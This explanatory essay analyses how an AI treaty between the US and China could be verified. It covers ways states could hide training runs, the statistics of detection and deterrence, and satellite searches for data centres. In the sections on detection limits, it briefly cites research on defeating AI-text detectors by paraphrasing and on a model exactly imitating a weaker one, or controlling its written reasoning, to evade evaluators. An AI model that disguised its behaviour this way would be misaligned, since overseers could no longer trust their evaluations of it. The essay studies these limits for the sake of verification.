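# Will advanced AI help treaty inspectors more than it helps cheaters?

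## What inspectors would have to find, and where AI enters

In arms control, verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. States have done this for decades with missiles, nuclear material and nuclear tests, using satellites, sensors and visiting inspectors. Researchers are increasingly studying whether states could do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), so that rival powers could limit their most advanced AI development, or at least keep each other informed of it, without relying on each other's word.

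Unlike a missile, AI can be used for both inspection and cheating. Mark Daley, writing in the defence and foreign-policy outlet War on the Rocks in August 2026, describes AI as at once the object of a treaty, a tool for monitoring it and a source of better evasion. An inspector can use an AI system to go through more customs records than any human staff could finish, but a government with something to hide can use a similar system to fabricate those records.

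### A reference case

Daley bases his argument on a hypothetical, deliberately demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each country agrees to declare in advance every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that threshold breaks the agreement unless the country has declared it and submitted it to monitoring.

*Training* builds or changes an AI model. Software feeds the model a vast number of examples and adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. *Inference* is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both happen mostly on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, and companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Each multiplication or addition is one operation, and a *compute threshold*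 is a cutoff for the total number of operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a more ambitious proposal that would halt dangerous development altogether, relies on the same kind of threshold and on tracking chips and their use.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that reaches roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak. The size of a run is then

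$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

where $C$ is the total number of operations, $N$ the number of H100-equivalents, $r$ the peak speed of one of them, $u$ the fraction of that speed which the chips achieve in practice, and $t$ the running time in seconds. Daley leaves his threshold open. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it stood at $10^{26}$ operations and that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would then reach the threshold after about 290 days, and a hundred thousand after about 29. A single chip would need almost eight thousand years, which is why a rule of this sort can leave university laboratories and small firms alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise confine themselves to the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months.

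In Daley's scheme, national law requires laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The two governments jointly run a technical secretariat that receives a narrow set of those records, compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and asks for access when the evidence suggests a breach. The parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be.

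Both sides go on developing AI, but each gets timely warning when the other starts something large. According to Daley, two rivals would want this only if they expected that development would continue on both sides, that a small lead would not turn into a lasting monopoly, and that an emergency effort to catch up after a surprise would cost more than secrecy is worth. If a large enough lead gave a decisive advantage, the leading country would have no reason to accept monitoring. Daley assumes this common interest without trying to establish it. He also leaves out the other states that host chips and cloud services, whose cooperation a real agreement would need.

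A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model, but the model's abilities also depend on the training method. As researchers find more efficient algorithms, a training run below the threshold can produce a model that once required a run above it. Even inspectors who did their job perfectly would have no violation to report. Baker and colleagues make the general point that proof of compliance with a technical rule does not establish whether the rule addresses the danger.

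### Three ways to cheat

The *concealer* is a party that secretly breaks the agreement, and the *inspector* is whoever checks compliance, whether an international body or a rival government. A party's *declaration* is its formal statement of its chips, sites and computing work. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's task into confirming that declared computing was what the party claimed and confirming that no undeclared computing took place, whether in known data centres, in hidden ones or across large scattered collections of chips. This leaves the concealer three main routes.

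A cheating state can do the forbidden work at an *undeclared site*, a data centre missing from its declaration. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs power and cooling on an industrial scale, so it leaves *signatures*, measurable traces such as heat, electricity demand, purchases or network traffic. AI could help the inspector search far more images and power data than human analysts can, and rank the places that deserve a closer look. It could also help the concealer predict what such a search would detect, and plan a site that resembles ordinary industry.

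Any such site needs chips. The concealer could divert them by moving them out of the stock the inspector knows about, or by buying them through parties the inspector does not connect with the programme. AI could help the inspector match sales, shipping papers and company registers across many languages, and notice chips that left a factory but never appeared in a declared inventory. It could also help the concealer produce many false company histories, invoices and correspondence, with little extra effort for each additional false trail.

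The concealer can instead leave every chip at its declared location and lie about what the chips are doing. It can record a forbidden training run as inference for customers, or one large run as several small, unrelated ones. AI could help the inspector read logs in bulk and test whether the work they describe would have produced the power use and network traffic that instruments recorded. It could also help the concealer write logs that agree with one another and arrange the forbidden work so that its measurements look like those of permitted work.

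An undeclared site and a diverted shipment both hide part of $N$, the number of chips in the formula. False records leave $N$ unchanged but misstate what the chips did and for how long. Daley warns against treating such cases as one problem. A secret cluster is a detection problem, while a run split among firms or countries is a problem of accounting and attribution, because the inspector may see every piece and still fail to add them up.

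Inspectors would find it easier to recognise a big AI data centre than to establish what it is used for. Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and biotechnology from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A big AI data centre is closer to a silo from outside, but its use is ambiguous, like a fermenter's, because the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

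The inspector also has to be quick. A hundred thousand H100-equivalents would finish a training run at the illustrative threshold above in about a month, so if the other government got solid proof only after six weeks, the concealer would already have its model.

### Who does the checking

A government can watch a rival with its own satellites, intercepts and informants without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among six largely independent layers of verification, and judge that a state may be able to use it on its own. However, its effectiveness is unclear, and third parties would find its results harder to verify. The other five layers mostly depend on the inspected side's cooperation. They are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes,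 and interviews with staff.

Agreed inspection comes in different forms, and Panda and McKeon (2026), who both have a background in nuclear weapons policy, observe in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often move between them without noticing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works within a state to check that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and aims to detect in good time any diversion of material that could go into a weapon. Arms control verification works between states, which agree on a protocol for judging whether each observes the limits they accepted. It can range from extremely intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, the 1987 US-Soviet agreement that abolished a class of missiles, to entirely remote, as with the international network of sensors for detecting nuclear tests.

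Daley's reference case draws on both models. The agreement is between two states, but the secretariat reconciles records with inventories much as the IAEA does. National intelligence would continue alongside the secretariat's work and would matter most for undeclared sites, which inspectors have no reason to visit until evidence points to them. Intelligence is much less useful against false records. A satellite image of a declared data centre reveals little about which program the chips are running, so short of espionage, an inspector would need logs or instruments on the premises.

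Researchers disagree about how well the agreed part could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more guarded, and expect that cheats could get round the hardware-based layers until research makes substantial progress. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) is the most confident of the three. It argues that inspectors who can question staff, examine hardware and see digital records could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. That seems right for laboratories that let inspectors in, but is less convincing for a building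 that no inspector knows about.

Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and Daley's own example supports them. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not a technical result. The treaty of that year did not ban underground tests. Better analysis might have reduced the doubt, but Daley argues that in the case of AI it would also expose more of the inspected side's secrets, which gives that side a reason to refuse.

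### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, no treaty resembles the reference case. The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

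Pressure for something larger grew during 2026, much of it from the industry. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in the newsletter amodo. Pacing here means controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are created. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and extend it abroad later. By late November a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, was calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

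The governments have moved more slowly. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, both sides announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange to follow in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", or SI, where Beijing writes AI. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents. Both would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, he said.

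Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments had set up the dialogue and he expected them to exchange good practice in testing models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. He made no commitment to limit development, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, while Trump rejected global rules that might control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

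Bessent afterwards reported one point of substance, that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, also notes that in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. VOA observed that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Public accounts do not make clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the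 G20 summit in Miami.

None of this commits either country to declaring a training run. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Three competing answers

If the politics did change, the two governments would need to judge whether AI helps the inspector or the cheater more. Some expect detection to gain more, because a cheater must keep every trace consistent with every other, while an inspector with constant analytical help from AI needs to find only one that does not fit. Others expect concealment to gain more, because the cheater knows the truth, chooses the time and place, and can rehearse against the same kind of system that the inspector will use. Allison and Herzog have built a formal model of this race between hiding and finding.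 A third view is that the answer depends on the type of evidence, since AI can produce a false invoice with almost no effort but cannot remove the heat from a hundred thousand working chips.

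## How to measure which side is ahead

A claim that AI has put inspectors or cheaters ahead involves at least three quantities. The *detection probability*, $p$, is the chance that a violation raises an alarm within a stated time. The *false-alarm rate*, $\alpha$, is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm. The *time to detection* is the time from the start of a violation to the alarm.

Any one of these measures is nearly worthless alone. An inspector can raise the detection probability $p$ to 100 per cent by flagging every building in the country, or cut the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ to zero by flagging none. Time matters just as much. Suppose a monthly check has a 20 per cent chance of catching a hidden site, independently each month. Over a year, the chance of catching it is $1-0.8^{12}$, or 93 per cent. But a site with a hundred thousand H100-equivalents would finish the illustrative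 training run in about 29 days, so the same check would have roughly a 20 per cent chance of catching it in time. According to *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), the two error probabilities are enough to judge an inspection procedure if time plays no role in how the players value the outcomes, but time plays a large role in a race to train a model.

The concealer also chooses when to cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends an older model in which an inspector must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, while the inspected party counts the visits. After the last visit, the inspected party can cheat safely. An average detection probability for the whole year would not show that gap.

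### Five sites among a million buildings

A country might have a million buildings to screen, five of which are hidden data centres. Suppose a screening system flags 95 per cent of hidden sites and 0.1 per cent of innocent buildings. These rates are illustrative, not measured results from any satellite classifier. On average, the system would flag 4.75 of the five hidden sites and about 1,000 innocent buildings, so only about one flag in 210 would be right.

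The detector is good, but its targets are extremely rare. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell 2026) makes the same point about software that detects AI-written essays. Suppose a detector classifies 95 per cent of both human and machine essays correctly. If 1 per cent of essays are machine-written, only about 16 per cent of its accusations will be right, compared with 95 per cent if half the essays are machine-written.

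By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged building is a hidden site are the odds before screening multiplied by $p/\alpha$. Here the starting odds are about 1 to 200,000 and the multiplier is 950, which gives 1 to 210. A second filter multiplies the odds again, provided its errors are independent of the first filter's. The table assumes that the second filter also catches 95 per cent of hidden sites and flags 1 per cent of the innocent buildings it screens.

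| Stage | Hidden sites left | Innocent buildings left | Chance that a remaining building is a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 5 | 999,995 | 0.0005% |
| After the first filter | 4.75 | about 1,000 | 0.5% |
| After the second filter | about 4.5 | about 10 | about 31% |

An inspectorate could visit ten or fifteen buildings, though even that many might be hard to negotiate. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a number of inspections between three and seven.

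Each added filter also loses some real sites. Five independent filters that each catch 95 per cent of real sites would together keep only 77 per cent. It is also hard to find filters that are independent, though easy to assume that they are. A steelworks is hot and uses a lot of electricity, so one that sets off a false alarm on a heat sensor may well set off another in a check on electricity demand. In the worst case, the second filter removes none of the 1,000 false alarms. Mahran (2026) proves a related result in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a theoretical paper on evaluating AI systems, showing that an added monitor sharpens an evaluation only if it separates cases that no existing monitor separates.

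A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the material it is tested on. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written. Another group built detectors for a single standardised exam and reported that they separated human from AI writing almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. An inspector who tunes a system on one country's warehouses should expect a different error rate on another's.

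### A limit on any detector

Better AI should let an inspector lower $\alpha$ and raise $p$ at the same time, but only up to a limit that depends on how much honest and disguised signals overlap.

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that an honest site gives the reading $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a disguised one does. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

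It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no reading in common. It also equals the largest possible gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any single set of readings. Every alarm rule, however clever the software behind it, amounts to choosing a set of readings that will trigger the alarm. Under $P$ the probability of that set is the false-alarm rate, and under $Q$ it is the detection probability. Hence

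$$p \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}.$$

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for AI-written text, which corresponds to the disguised signal here. If TV is 0.1 and the inspector tolerates 1 per cent false alarms, one observation catches at most 11 per cent of violations. Catching 90 per cent at that false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

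The inspector may do much worse than 11 per cent. For example, a meter might read low, medium or high. At honest sites it reads low 30 per cent of the time, medium 50 per cent and high 20 per cent, and at disguised sites it reads low 20 per cent of the time, medium 50 per cent and high 30 per cent. TV is 0.1. If the inspector flags every high reading, $p$ is 30 per cent and $\alpha$ is 20 per cent, exactly at the limit. But to bring false alarms down to 1 per cent, the inspector can flag only one high reading in twenty, chosen at random, and $p$ falls to 1.5 per cent.

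A rare but unmistakable slip in the disguise helps an inspector far more than a slight shift in the averages, even when the total variation distance (TV) is the same. Suppose a disguised site behaves like an honest one nine times in ten, and the tenth time gives a reading that no honest site ever produces. The inspector then catches 10.9 per cent of disguised sites at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

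In Schnell's words, the overlap "belongs to the statistical experiment, not to the ingenuity of the classifier". Better analysis can bring an inspector's detector closer to the limit set by that overlap, but to raise the limit, the inspector has to measure something else or measure more. The concealer lowers the limit by making $Q$ look more like $P$.

Sadasivan and colleagues tested how well a simple disguise, paraphrasing, hides AI-written text from a detector. They took passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a watermark, a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words, and had another model paraphrase them repeatedly. With false alarms held at 1 per cent, the share of passages detected fell from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent. In a separate rating study, people still gave 89 per cent of such paraphrases high marks for grammar or text quality. The detection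 result covers only one detector, so it doesn't show that no detector could succeed.

They also estimated that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, produce text closer to human writing in total variation (TV) distance. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, which can erase real differences between the two kinds of text. The trend suggests, but does not establish, that the distance without this grouping also shrank.

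### What repeated observation adds

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) objects that a detector often has more than one text to examine. Someone who suspects that a bot runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. Each post may be nearly uninformative, but the evidence accumulates across them.

For $n$ independent observations, each with the same TV, the distance $\mathrm{TV}_n$ between the two complete sets of readings satisfies

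$$\mathrm{TV}_n \ge 1-(1-\mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}.$$

The inequality follows from a more general one in *Cutoffs for product chains* (Chen and Kumagai, 2017), a mathematical paper on random processes. The proof uses a second measure of overlap, $B=\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the overlap for $n$ observations is $B^n$. For a single observation, $B$ is at most $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{TV}^2}$. For any pair of distributions, 1 minus their total variation distance is at most their overlap. Together, these give $1-\mathrm{TV}_n \le B^n \le (1-\mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}$.

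If TV is 0.1 for a single observation, a hundred observations guarantee a distance of only about 0.39, but a thousand guarantee 0.993. The best test on a thousand observations therefore has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to less than 0.7 per cent, so it almost always catches a disguise that would escape a single look at least 89 per cent of the time.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when the inspector checks many buildings. The guarantee would allow a rate of 0.66 per cent, so the inspector could wrongly flag about 6,600 of a million innocent buildings. To guarantee an average of no more than one false alarm, the inspector would need about 2,750 independent observations of each building, or nearly three billion in total. Software might be able to read that many, which no human staff could do.

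The number of observations the inspector needs also depends on the kind of error in the disguise. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proves that knowing only the single-observation TV leaves an unavoidable gap between the best and worst cases for $n$ observations, and that the gap grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that closes the gap up to a constant factor, but using it requires knowing the distributions themselves. Of the two flawed disguises above, the one that slips unmistakably one time in ten takes 44 observations to reach a distance of 0.99, while the three-reading meter takes about 325.

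Chakraborty and colleagues support their argument with experiments on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs. They score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one, where 50 per cent is guessing. When a simple classifier was given two independent passages instead of one, its score rose from 73 to 97 per cent. That gain is suspiciously large, because if the classifier's scores followed a normal distribution, a second passage of equal value would raise 73 per cent only to about 81. Something else in the set-up probably contributed. Their results for longer texts are easier to accept. The scores of ready-made detectors rose from around 50 per cent to around 90 as the text grew, and paraphrasing lowered them by about 15 per cent, but they still rose with length.

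### How a concealer defeats repetition

Sadasivan and colleagues answer that real samples are rarely independent and often few. Sentences in one document depend on each other, and a teacher cannot demand ten more essays from a suspected student. Chakraborty and colleagues do have a theorem for dependent samples, which shows that the number of samples needed rises as the dependence gets stronger.

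Suppose the thousand readings come in 20 blocks of 50, at honest and disguised sites alike, and every reading in a block repeats the first. The inspector then has 20 observations instead of a thousand, and the guaranteed distance drops from 0.993 to about 0.10. A concealer can try to create such repetition by deriving every log, invoice and meter reading from one carefully made fictional schedule. If the schedule is convincing, a thousand records drawn from it add very little evidence that it is false.

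Correlation can also give a cheat away, because readings that move together would stand out if those at honest sites varied independently. Correlation helps the concealer only where honest readings also move together, as hourly power readings from a real data centre do, or where the inspector's software examines each record separately.

Repeating an inspection does not help against exact imitation. When TV is zero, the guaranteed distance is zero for every $n$, and $p$ cannot exceed $\alpha$. Mahran reaches the same conclusion for AI evaluation, where no evaluator that sees only a model's behaviour can detect that it is exactly imitating a weaker one.

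An inspector can look for evidence that the concealer does not control. Mahran shows that a model that controls one channel, such as its written reasoning, can hide the difference between two cases only if the channels it cannot influence fail to distinguish them, provided the evaluator compares the channels. In a data centre, the operator writes the logs but cannot choose how much heat a given amount of electricity produces. The inspector can also request new evidence. Schnell contrasts a text detector, which receives a finished essay, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question after getting the last answer. An inspector who may demand another record or open another rack can likewise choose each check after seeing the result of the last.

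Both arguments from the text debate are sound, and Schnell finds that they don't contradict each other. Which one applies to an inspector depends on how much data the job provides. Months of readings from a declared data centre resemble the social media account with hundreds of posts, while a single shipping invoice is more like the student's essay.

### How much detection deters a cheat

An inspector needs to catch only enough violations to make cheating not worth the risk. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps a legal obligation it may want to break. The ideal inspection scheme induces the other party to comply.

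Set the payoff from compliance at zero. A cheat gains $G$ if undetected and loses $L$ if caught, so cheating is worth $(1-p)G-pL$ on average. That is positive, and cheating pays, unless

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses the same payoffs, with $G$ as the criminal's profit and $L$ as the fine. If $G$ is 3 and $L$ is 1, $p$ must exceed 0.75 to deter cheating. A cheater gains 0.2 on average when $p$ is 0.7 and loses 0.2 when it is 0.8.

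As $G$ grows, the threshold rises towards 1. With $L$ still at 1, it is 0.9 when $G$ is 9 and 0.99 when $G$ is 99. This is why Daley's assumption that a small lead will not turn into a lasting monopoly matters so much. If a secret training run could bring decisive power, even a 1 per cent chance of escape might tempt a government. A harsher penalty lowers the threshold, to only 0.1 when $G$ is 3 and $L$ is 27, but the other state has to be willing to impose that penalty on a great power. An inspector limited to the 11 per cent in the earlier example would need a penalty more than eight times the gain.

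The formula assumes that a cheater who is caught gains nothing. If the alarm comes after the training run has finished, the cheater may keep the model and still incur the penalty, netting $G-L$. With $G=3$ and $L=1$, that is a net gain of 2, even if detection is certain. So $p$ should count only alarms that come early enough to prevent the gain.

False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they punish the honest. If a false alarm costs an innocent party the same $L$, compliance is worth $-\alpha L$ instead of zero, and the condition becomes

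$$p > \frac{G+\alpha L}{G+L}.$$

At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the threshold in the example rises from 0.75 to 0.8, so an inspector who catches more cheats by raising alarms on weaker evidence loses part of the benefit. With a TV of 0.1 and the same $G$ and $L$, an alarm rule based on one observation could meet this condition only if it raised false alarms on more than 86 per cent of innocent parties. A rule based on a thousand independent observations would meet it easily.

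In a related version of the game, the inspector also decides each time whether an inspection is worth its cost. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the paradox that each side's equilibrium behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs. If an inspection costs $k$ and catching a violation is worth $r$ to the inspector, the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the probability of cheating is $k/r$, so that is the equilibrium rate of cheating. A heavier penalty doesn't change this rate, because the inspector responds by inspecting less often. If AI halved the cost of an inspection, though, the rate would also halve. A treaty body that commits to a fixed inspection rate avoids the paradox, and the simple threshold applies again.

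Two states that expect to deal with each other for decades also have future cooperation to lose. Their situation is closer to the repeated game built by RAND, an American research organisation. In every version, though, the cheater acts on its own estimate of $p$. An inspector who keeps a powerful method secret may catch more violations, but the method cannot deter a government that does not know it exists.

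## Finding undeclared data centres from images, heat and electricity

A large AI data centre is hard to miss. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need more land than 450 football pitches and enough electricity for the population of Seattle. A cheater could manage with much less land and electricity, but would still need a building, a power supply and a way to get rid of heat. Inspectors can use satellites to look for the building and the heat, but they usually need help from the country's own utilities to get electricity records.

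### Searching satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how civilian analysts already do much of this work. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. Its analysts collect candidate sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and older databases, and sometimes start with only the name of a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in an Ohio business park, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

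From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory, so the analysts look for a combination of features. Rectangular cooling units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof. Rows of backup generators, usually diesel, stand along its sides, and a substation connects it to the grid. In the United States a substation looks like a grey slab with metal boxes and cables on it, but in China it is often inside a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large hall with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

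The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of size. The analysts count the units, estimate the capacity of each from its type, dimensions and fans, and calculate

$$P = \frac{n \times c}{h}$$

where $P$ is the power of the computing equipment, $n$ the number of cooling units, $c$ the capacity of one unit, and $h$ a correction for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit stated the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

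Few estimates are that close. Equipment specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure. Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice, and expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. In checks against other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value, although the analysts had tuned the model partly on that evidence. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

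Even an exact power figure leaves computing capacity uncertain, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of power for computing at a site in Inner Mongolia, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 on 237 MW. An inspector who assumed the Huawei site used Google's chips would overstate its capacity by about three-quarters. If the capacity estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, a training run expected to last 29 days might take anything from two weeks to two months.

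The analysts check their estimates against permits and company documents. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Six sources on the Abilene site gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

Images can also correct company announcements and permit records. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from August still showed bare foundations at one end of the building. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35.

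Anyone hiding a data centre would issue no press release and could keep its permits out of public view, so inspectors would lose the leads that start most of these searches and the documents that confirm them. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images good for following construction but poor for finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to recognise. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79. This figure can't be treated as the probability of detecting a hidden site, because the analysts concentrate on large, recent sites and leave out many that nobody is hiding, but also benefit from companies that advertise theirs.

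Inspectors have the most time to find a data centre while it is being built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years, far longer than the illustrative 29-day run. Over that period, satellite images can show cleared land, foundations, steel frames, roofs and finally cooling equipment. A cheater who converts an existing building avoids most of this exposure.

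### Automating the search

Searching a whole country for undeclared data centres requires an enormous number of images. According to the Federation of American Scientists, analysts need a resolution of at least 50 centimetres to identify a data centre's features, and commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one set of images of China would cost over $140 million. A government with its own satellites could avoid that bill, but people or software would still have to examine the images. Development Seed, which used machine learning to map power lines for the World Bank, had to process tens of millions of images per country at about the same resolution.

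AI can find some kinds of facility in satellite images. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) presents a world map of commercial solar plants and onshore wind turbines that a machine-learning system found this way, with construction dates going back to October 2017. The project relied on existing labelled examples and used a second model to filter out false positives. Data centres are harder to find. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers only 99 sites, which gives a model few examples to learn from, and no model can train on hidden sites that nobody has found.

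The most specific public claim about what satellites can detect rests on a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 MW and the smallest site the classifier found.

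Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites there were. If there were 20, finding all of them would still be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detection probability as low as 86 per cent. They also do not report the classifier's false-alarm rate, which would determine whether an inspector could use it on a whole country. They acknowledge that a single study shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be better at detecting these sites.

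The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centres currently "primarily conceptual". Clymer's result does not really contradict this, since sorting a sample of sites is much easier than searching a whole country for them.

### What remains visible at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how detection changes as a site shrinks. They assume roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 10 MW corresponds to 10,000.

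| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Detection if undisguised | Detection if disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Reliable | Likely, but not certain |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mostly possible | Uncertain |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Much harder | Harder still |
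| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a container | Not feasible from outside | Not feasible from outside |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square metres but needs the cooling plant normally found on a much larger building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. At that rate, a country with a million commercial buildings could have up to 30,000 smaller ones with a tower, so inspectors have to look for an unusual number of towers for a building's size. Vendors' designs for 1,000 H100-equivalents replace the towers with air-cooled chillers, which also serve supermarkets and mid-size offices. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, with cooling units of a type found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

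Some much larger sites lack the usual visible signs of cooling even though nobody is hiding them. According to Epoch AI, a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. A government willing to pay for inefficient cooling might still choose it to avoid detection.

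Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They give no probabilities and describe the uncertainty as large. They consider only technical feasibility, so legal and political obstacles might stop an inspector before technical limits do.

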